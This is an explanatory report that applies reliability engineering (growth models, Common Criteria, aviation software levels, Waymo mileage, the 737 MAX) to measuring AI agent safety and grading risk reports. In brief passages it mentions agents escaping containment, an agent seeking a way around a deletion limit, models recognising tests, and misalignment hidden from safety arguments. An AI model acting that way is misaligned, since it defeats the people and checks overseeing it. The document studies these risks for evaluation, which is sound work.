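Collections of published incidents are a poor guide to which developer has the safer agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company chose to publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. The OECD's incident monitor has a similar bias because it builds entries, such as *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), from news coverage.

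The main thing missing from published incident counts is the number of tasks the agents performed. Suppose that one developer publishes 19 incidents from 50 million agent tasks and another publishes 4 from 2 million (the task counts are invented). The first has the better record, with about 0.4 incidents per million tasks compared with 2, but a reader without the task counts would conclude the opposite. Developers already know how many tasks their agents perform, so publishing this number would be much easier than agreeing on what counts as an incident.

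A refinery needs years to collect a handful of events, but a developer whose agents perform millions of tasks a month could estimate a new model's Tier 3 rate within days. The developer would need a separate estimate for each model, because a five-year average would mix many models together.

The simple calculation for refineries would be too optimistic for AI models, because it treats events as independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas a corroded pipe at one refinery doesn't corrode pipes at the others. Fifty deletions at fifty companies in one week might come from a single mistake that one update could fix. Developers would therefore need to report the number of distinct causes as well as the number of events.

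## Estimate how often software will fail

Refineries count events at plants that are already running. Software developers can start counting failures before anyone depends on a program, because they spend months running it and repairing it when it fails. Since the early 1970s, statisticians have used records of those failures to predict how often the finished program will fail.

A wrong formula in a program is there from the first day, unlike wear in a pump, and gives a wrong answer whenever the input that triggers it arrives. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that these failures still look random because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Engineers can therefore state a failure rate per hour for software too.

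### A curve through the failures

A *reliability growth model* describes how failures become rarer as programmers repair faults. Testers run the program and log the time of each failure, programmers repair the fault, and testing resumes. A statistician then fits a curve to the log and extends it to predict the remaining failure rate. In one of the best-known models, which Goel and Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of failures after *t* hours of testing is

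a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here *a* is the number of faults the program had at the start, and *b* is the rate at which each remaining fault shows itself. The failure rate at any moment is the number of faults left multiplied by *b*. With 100 faults and *b* = 0.01 per hour:

| Hours of testing | Faults found | Faults left | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 86 | 14 | 0.14 |
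| 300 | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |

After 300 hours of testing, the program fails about once every 20 hours. Another 230 hours would reduce that to once every 200 hours, so a manager can compare the cost of more testing with the cost of the failures it would prevent.

Many such models exist, and Littlewood says that nobody can tell in advance which one suits a given program. Statisticians therefore try several on the program's own history, for example by using the early failures to predict the later ones, and keep the models that predicted well. He considers the results accurate in many cases if the reliability target is modest.

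### One failure in a billion hours

The target for the most critical aircraft systems is about one failure in a billion hours. The Goel–Okumoto curve reaches that rate after about 2,070 hours, or 12 weeks of continuous testing. To show that rate directly with 99% confidence, testers would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. (The rule of three is for 95% confidence, and for 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.) Even with 10,000 copies of the program running day and night, the test would take more than 50 years.

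The curve gets there so quickly because the model assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but real faults differ greatly. Littlewood cites data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

Suppose that the program in the example has its 100 ordinary faults and another 50 of this rare kind. Five thousand years is 43.8 million hours, so the rare faults together cause

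50 ÷ 43.8 million = about 1 failure in 876,000 hours

After 2,070 hours of testing, the true failure rate would be more than 1,000 times the rate the curve predicts. The testers would have no warning, because their log would fit the curve well and the chance that any rare fault had appeared by then is about 1 in 420.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a model that allows for increasingly rare faults. Their data came from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, each new fault appeared about a quarter as often as the one before. If that pattern continued, the program would need 23 repairs before it was reliable enough for a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding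 the last fault that needed repair would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even a program that received only one input a minute, and that testers could run at 1,000 times its normal speed, would need 19 to 66 years of testing.

Littlewood describes the same effect as a law of diminishing returns. Testers of a command and control system needed 6,380 seconds of running time to reach an average of 289 seconds between failures, and 74,364 seconds to reach an average of 1,054. Testing time rose almost twelvefold for less than a fourfold gain because the remaining faults were harder to find and fixing them improved reliability less.

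Growth models usually assume that every repair works, but a bad repair can add faults that make a program far less reliable than before, and the earlier log would contain no sign of them. For systems that people's lives depend on, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free time since the last repair.

He and Strigini also worked out how much that failure-free time is worth. If engineers start with almost no idea of the failure rate and the program then runs for *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

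t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. For a 99% chance, the engineers would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure.

### Three versions and a vote

Hardware engineers get very high reliability by using several parts that do the same job. Software engineers have tried to do the same by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' answers by vote. The system gives a wrong answer only when at least two versions fail on the same input.

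Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

At one input a second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours, so three ordinary programs would together make an extremely reliable one. But Butler and Finelli show that if the failures aren't independent, the same three versions could fail anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours.

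In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and some inputs are harder for everyone. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

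Engineers can't justify the claim by testing whether their own versions are independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers would probably see no joint failure in a century of testing. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the real one.

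Several versions are still usually better than one, but finding out how much better takes as much testing as the original claim did.

Littlewood finds more promise in pairing a complicated system with a very simple one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a main protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a hard-wired backup that is much simpler. Nobody would believe that the main system is perfect, but engineers might prove that the backup is, or at least say that there is only a 1% chance that it contains any flaw. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and its failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a flaw:

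1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 failure in 1,000,000 demands

The calculation is cautious because it assumes that a flawed backup always fails when the main system does. The company with the maintenance agent could apply the same reasoning to the rule that blocks any deletion of more than 1,000 rows, since the rule, unlike the model, is a few lines of code that someone can check completely. The multiplication holds for accidental deletions but not for an agent that looks for a way around the rule, because that agent's failures would be related to the rule's flaw.

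### Modest targets can be shown

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to extreme reliability targets, which many systems don't have. Sizewell B's main protection system acts only when something goes wrong in the reactor, so its target is set as a probability of failure per demand. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Showing the same for one in 10,000 takes about 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size.

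The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts who reviewed the evidence during licensing agreed that it supported only one in 1,000. A new analysis of the whole plant found that this rate was acceptable, so the engineers dealt with the shortfall partly by relaxing the software's reliability requirement.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that failure rates can now be estimated quickly for small programs. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails at most once in a million runs takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. His test equipment, at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about four hours. Some programs have few enough possible inputs to test them all. A program that takes three eight-bit numbers and three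 yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in under four hours.

Ashmore also explains why a modest estimate of a program's failure rate is useful. Suppose a machine fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails once in 100 times and part C once in 100,000. Engineers sometimes assume an absurdly low failure rate for the program, such as one in 10³¹, which makes part C look like the only thing worth improving. If the program's rate is really one in 100, it and its backup fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as part C, so the engineers should spend their money on the program and its backup.

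### A figure that belongs to one use

All these calculations assume that testers draw inputs in the proportions that occur in real use. Engineers call that mix of inputs and conditions the *operational profile*.

For example, suppose a bank's program fails on one domestic payment in a million and one foreign payment in 1,000. If 1% of payments are foreign, it fails about once in 91,000 payments. If the bank expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 20%, the same program fails about once in 5,000 payments, so the earlier estimate no longer applies.

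The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number describing that speed became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

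A small difference in use can make a program's past record a poor guide to how often it will fail. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The past records that a supplier gives a customer usually leave out that combination, so if it occurs now and then in the customer's plant, the program will fail there regularly despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer told assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals at all, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

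Ladkin adds that testers must notice every failure, including failures that other failures hide. He also doubts that anyone can meet the conditions for something as complicated as an operating system. Its behavior depends on everything that has happened since it was switched on, so each run from start to shutdown counts as a single input, and probably no two runs have ever been identical.

### Software that did what its specification said

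Reliability means doing what the specification requires, while safety means not causing harm. A program can do either without the other.

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software was designed to raise the spoilers, the wing panels that press an aircraft onto its wheels, only when both main landing gears carried enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. This rule was meant to keep the spoilers from opening in flight, which could cause a crash. But the aircraft touched down on its right gear, the wheels didn't spin up on the wet runway, and the left gear touched down about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit a bank, and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but also cited the design features that had limited the braking.

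The software met its specification throughout, so a reliability log would have recorded no failure. Littlewood points out that a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification gives no protection if the specification is wrong. Conversely, a railway signal that sometimes turns red for no reason is unreliable, but this failure is safe because trains stop.

The maintenance agent has hardly any specification. If someone tells it to clear out the old tables and it deletes one that the billing system still needs, that may or may not count as a failure, depending on who wrote the list of failures. The company therefore has to define the harmful outcomes, such as lost orders or leaked records, and count them separately from tasks the agent got wrong.

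### 271 million driverless miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to prove safety by counting. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, developers would need

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

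without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it matched the human rate, they would need about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes, except in the last row, which uses the national death rate.

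| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | about 3 | not given separately | unsettled |

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Serious crashes are rarer, but with 3 for Waymo against 58 for human drivers, the reduction is very unlikely to be below about 85%. Waymo's count could rise a little, because it leaves out cases for which the company has not yet obtained a police report.

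Deaths are harder to assess, because at the average driver's death rate only about three would have occurred in that distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely have met the test. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and after a single death the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo's comparison would include that crash because it counts crashes regardless of fault. The company says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

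The totals don't settle some narrower questions. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that opened an airbag, against an expected 13, and the difference could easily be chance. The mileage covers city streets but not freeways, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. It also combines every version of the software since the service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a firm conclusion, and that it checks each new version by other methods before release. Under Littlewood's rule, the mileage count would restart with each new version.

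An independent IIHS study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 also found fewer crashes, but the results varied by city. *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The company's overall rate would therefore mislead a city deciding whether to admit its cars.

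### Why the methods fit AI models badly

An AI model does not meet most of the conditions behind these estimates. Developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. Retraining a model changes the weights behind everything it does, whereas repairing a fault in ordinary software changes a few lines, so there is a stronger case for treating each version of a model as new.

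A rate measured on ordinary requests also doesn't apply to attackers. Once somebody finds wording that causes a failure and posts it online, the failure rate for anyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Ordinary use changes too, as customers use a chatbot for new tasks or a company gives its agent another tool. An agent's next step depends on everything it has read and done so far, so a long agent run has the same problem as Ladkin's operating system.

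A popular chatbot can give, within days, the three million answers needed to show that harmful ones are rarer than one in a million, but somebody has to recognise the harmful ones. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms. If one answer in a million is actually harmful, about three real cases would be mixed in with them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

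Researchers have recently tried to estimate such rates before release. One approach is to reproduce the operational profile, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does with a pipeline that simulates a model's deployment. As with the scripted tests of Claude models, the simulation has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't detect that it is a test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each question an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given behaviour, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. This probability is tiny for most questions, and the risk comes from the few for which it is largest. The researchers found that the largest probabilities in a sample of questions grow predictably with the size of the sample.

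As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test questions produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 10,000 does so once in 100,000 tries. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million questions will do so once in 1,000 tries. A developer could predict that rate after testing only 10,000 questions, before the public has asked a million.

This is extrapolation, as the Goel–Okumoto curve is, but over a much shorter distance and with a check. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, then compared the forecasts with the behaviour that emerged at larger numbers of questions. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the test had used, whereas the aircraft claim extrapolates from 2,070 hours of testing to 4.6 billion, a factor of more than two million. The forecasts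 depend on the developer's sample of questions resembling the ones people will ask, so a determined attacker can still find something worse.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given question. If that happens once in 10,000 tries, estimating the rate to within 20% by asking repeatedly would take about 960,000 tries. The researchers instead sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by altering its internal signals as it runs. They then calculate how likely the original model was to give each answer, and use this to correct for the change.

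Suppose that the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500, and that the original model was on average 5,000 times less likely to write each of them:

250/500 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 10,000

With this method, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about that size. It requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. The correction multiplies a ratio for every word in the answer, so it tends to become erratic as answers get longer. This makes it much easier to get an estimate for a one-paragraph reply than for the maintenance agent, which may issue 50 commands in a single task.

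## Grade the evidence apart from the function: assurance levels

The fourth decision is how much evidence to ask for. Testers often can't measure a very low failure rate, but they can still report how thoroughly somebody looked for failures. Engineers use *assurance* to mean the amount and quality of evidence that a system does what its makers claim. Computer security has a scale that grades assurance alone. Aviation also has an assurance scale, but the grade a system needs depends on how much harm its failure could do.

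### What a product must do, and how closely someone checked

Governments that buy firewalls, smart cards and operating systems want someone other than the seller to examine them. Many use the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a standard with two kinds of requirement. *Functional requirements* specify what the product must do, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. *Assurance requirements* specify what evidence the developer must provide and what the evaluators must do with it, such as repeating a sample of the developer's tests.

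The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, contain only assurance requirements. They remain in the current edition, which ISO (2026) published this spring. The table summarises the levels as defined in the previous edition, Common Criteria (2022).

| Level | What evaluators examine, in addition to the level below | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a specification | Those using publicly known flaws |
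| EAL2 | A basic design and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design and the controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | A module-by-module design and part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A design in a semi-formal notation, with strict rules of meaning | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of some of the security rules | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical version of the high-level design, and all of the developer's tests instead of a sample | High |

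EAL4 is usually the highest level a developer can afford to reach with an existing product. EAL7 is practical only for small products that do one thing.

The last column shows that a product at a higher level also has to resist more capable attackers, so the levels reflect more than evidence. But the evaluators test only the functions that the developer listed, in the setting that the developer assumed. Speed and convenience don't count, so a slow firewall and a fast one can both hold EAL4. Adding features usually makes a high level harder to reach, because the evaluators have more to examine.

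### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, as *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported. The evaluation had four steps:

1. The US National Security Agency wrote a *protection profile*, a list of requirements for a type of product. This one, the Controlled Access Protection Profile of 1999, asked an operating system to identify its users, let them decide who could open their files, clear memory before another user received it, and log security events.
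2. Microsoft wrote a *security target*, which stated what Windows 2000 claimed to do and which parts of it the evaluation would cover.
3. A commercial laboratory examined the design, some of the code and the tests.
4. Government validators checked the laboratory's work. They belonged to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA manages.

Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists this profile at EAL3. Microsoft went one level higher, so it supplied more evidence for the same short list of claims.

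The claims were weak. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidents and casual snooping. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, translated this as "Don't hook this to the internet" and ruled out email too. Most customers used both. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread across the internet and infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Windows 2000 or its successor, Windows XP. The certificate had never covered attacks by strangers on a network, so the worm didn't prove it wrong.

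Shapiro's essay became the best-known criticism of the evaluation. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list discussion, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile's description of its setting as one of "moderate" risk, which he blamed on a kind of grade inflation. He thought the people behind the Common Criteria were so worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult that they modestly exaggerated how effective each level was.

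In the essay, Shapiro also wrote that an EAL4 rating gives no information about the quality of the software, and METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, repeats the claim. It is too strong, because evaluators at EAL4 read part of the code and look for weaknesses. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post, puts more of the blame on readers who overstate what a level means. Even so, a scale that buyers regularly misread is a poor one for them, and vendors can print "EAL4" on a box much more easily than the assumptions in a profile.

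The certificate was also late. When it was announced, Windows 2000 had been on sale for 32 months, since February 2000, and Windows XP for a year.

### The United States drops the levels

For a time, starting in October 2007, NIAP accepted a product if it met a US government profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, so a vendor could still write its own claims and choose a high level for them. As a result, according to *EAL Certification is Dead*, a page by the security vendor Forum Systems, vendors usually drew a narrow boundary around the part of the product they submitted, then advertised the level without mentioning the boundary.

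In 2013, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on levels, according to another vendor's page, Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Buyers had found products hard to compare because two of them could meet the same profile at different levels. Evaluators now test each product against a profile for its type, and the product must match the profile exactly. This rule, called *exact conformance*, also prevents a vendor from adding a higher level just for show. Some product types also have fixed tests. For example, ND iTC, the technical group for routers and other network devices, publishes evaluation steps that every laboratory must follow.

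A profile could still leave out the most important part of a product. In February 2025, NIAP began requiring each profile to cover a product's core functionality. atsec, a company that evaluates products, quotes the definition as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Under that rule, testing only a firewall's login screen would not be enough to certify it.

A drawback of the US approach is that a new type of product has to wait until somebody writes a profile for it. Other countries still use the levels, and European schemes routinely certify smart-card chips at EAL5 and EAL6. The levels cause less trouble for smart cards because the cards are small and their buyers, mostly banks and governments, read the claims.

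### In aviation, severity sets the grade

Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule for systems on airliners, engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved. The rule describes rarity in terms such as "extremely improbable", and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the corresponding probabilities.

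| Class of failure | Worst effect | Chance allowed per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
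| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Higher than for a major failure | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

A catastrophic failure must also never result from a single fault, however rare that fault is.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new aircraft to do worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each of which gets an equal share:

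1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 is a guess. An aircraft with 500 such failures, each just meeting the target, would have five times the intended accident rate.

The last two columns come from DO-178C, the industry's software standard. An objective is a task that the developer must complete and document, such as checking that every requirement has a test. At Level A, someone other than the author must carry out the check for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of 62 at Level C.

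The levels also differ in how thorough the tests must be. Suppose an alarm should sound when the aircraft is in the air *and* its nose is too high. At Level B, one test with both conditions true and another with both false would be enough for that line of code. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed *or* by mistake. At Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they must also run a case with only one condition true. With the mistaken *or*, the alarm would sound in that case when it shouldn't.

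Engineers give software a level because, as Butler and Finelli showed, they can't test it for long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. A level is not a failure rate, so an engineer can't treat Level A as "one in a billion" and multiply it by the failure rate of a pump. No one has shown that meeting 71 objectives leads to fewer failures than meeting 62. The main evidence for the method is the good record of airliner software, whose worst accidents have mostly involved code that did what its requirements specified.

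### The 737 MAX

The aviation method depends on putting each failure in the right class. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds, as they would with other faults that move the tail.

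The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. Such a failure also causes the control column to shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so real crews had to find the cause amid several alarms. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without changing the classification.

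Because the class was only major, MCAS could rely on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. A catastrophic classification would have ruled that out. The difference in the targets is easy to underestimate. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulates 3,500 hours daily, so:

- a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours happens somewhere in the fleet every 29 days
- a failure that happens once in a billion hours happens once in about 780 years

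In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. A day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Some crews could survive the failure, but its classification has to account for crews that could not.

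The software moved the tail as its designers intended, so more rigorous work on the code would not have saved either aircraft. Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings from the two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### Three columns for an agent

The Windows and Boeing cases suggest that a safety statement about an AI system should have separate entries for the claim, the evidence and the grade of the evidence. For the maintenance agent, with invented figures, it might look like this:

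| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The database refuses any command that deletes more than 1,000 rows | An outside engineer read the whole rule and tried to break it | High |
| In ordinary work, the agent deletes live data on fewer than 1 task in 1,000 | The company ran 3,000 typical tasks and saw no deletion | Medium, because it covers only typical tasks |
| The agent will not send out the customer list, even if a bug report tells it to | The developer staged 50 such reports and the agent ignored them all | Low, because the sample is small, the developer ran it, and the agent may have known it was a test |

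Averaging the three grades would hide that the weakest evidence supports the claim about the worst harm. The leak is the worst harm because a leaked list can't be made private again, whereas a deleted order can be restored from a backup. If the company followed the sequence used in aviation, it would first class the leak as the most severe failure and then spend most of its testing budget on testing for leaks.

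The company could also repeat Boeing's mistakes. It might class a deletion as minor because it expects a colleague to notice and restore the table within an hour, much as Boeing's classification depended on the pilots. The company should test that assumption by deleting a copy of the table on a Saturday night, while the usual many other alerts are coming in. If it later raises the agent's limit from 1,000 rows to 100,000, it needs to classify the failure again.

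Much of the evidence behind the higher software levels has no equivalent for an AI model. At Level A a developer traces each line of code back to a requirement, and at EAL5 the developer describes the design in a strict notation. Nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements. Testers can still grade evidence on other things, such as who ran the test, how much access they had, how closely the test resembled real use and whether the model could recognise it as a test. The last of these makes the grade depend on capability, because the same clean result becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

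### Agreeing with a conclusion and failing its evidence

AI developers have started to publish long safety arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers models from February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

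Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks this conclusion into eight claims, half of them worded as likelihoods. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to corrupt a model, a review of the training the company used, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone.

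Phrases such as "very unlikely" describe how probable a claim is but not how good the evidence for it is. This matters when several arguments support one claim. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at even, and each argument alone would cut them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Four independent arguments would cut them to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. But if a model good at hiding its misalignment would defeat all four for the same reason, the probability would stay near 25%. Engineers face the same problem when they multiply the failure rates of three versions of a program. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count for much as an independent check.

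METR examined the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

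This review's verdict is low risk, but the reason for that verdict is as important. Evidence that a model is too weak to do much harm no longer applies when a stronger model arrives. Good evidence about alignment might have carried over, at least in part, but without it the next report has to start almost from the beginning.

The review itself deserves only a moderate grade. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have only the reviewers' word for both. A laboratory that evaluates a firewall also depends on the vendor for payment, but a standard specifies what the laboratory must see and a government body checks its work.

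METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether any redaction had affected its findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

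METR (2026) had also separated the conclusion from the evidence in the spring, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, but accepted it on other evidence. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR (2026) had assessed the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis under separate headings. These headings are a useful start on a grading scale, since a developer could do well on one and badly on the other.

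### What an auditor could check

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require this.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready for such audits. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. She therefore wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence first.

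The Windows 2000 evaluation supports her worry. If auditors mainly check whether a developer followed the safety framework it wrote, a clean audit could be thorough evidence for weak claims. A developer with a demanding framework might fail an audit that a developer with a vague one would pass. The US addressed this problem for security products by having someone other than the developer write the claims. A standards body could do the same for AI agents with access to live systems by writing a profile that names the harms to test for, such as deleted records, leaked data and attacks on outsiders, and specifies the tests. Like the US rule on core functionality, the profile would have to cover the work that companies sell the agents to do.

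Such a profile would have to be written before the researchers settle everything. It could start with claims that testers already know how to check, such as whether limits on deletion hold, and mark the rest as having low-grade evidence. Another difficulty is that developers replace their models every few months, so an annual audit would have to examine either one version or the process that produces them all. An auditor can grade the process once a year, but somebody still has to test each new model before customers use it.

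## Check whether an AI safety score only measures capability

The last of the five decisions is how to check the result. Suppose the developer of the maintenance agent releases a new version, which scores 90 on a safety benchmark where the old version scored 70. The new version may be more careful with customers' data. Or it may only understand software better, an improvement that would have raised any model's score by as much. Two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but scores from many models help.

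Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and in 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed two checks for it. Wang and colleagues used both in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't just follow measures of a different property. For example, a good anxiety questionnaire agrees with other anxiety questionnaires and doesn't just measure reading ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, also describes *predictive validity*, which is whether scores support claims about future behaviour.

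### Rank the models twice

Testers can check a safety benchmark in five steps:

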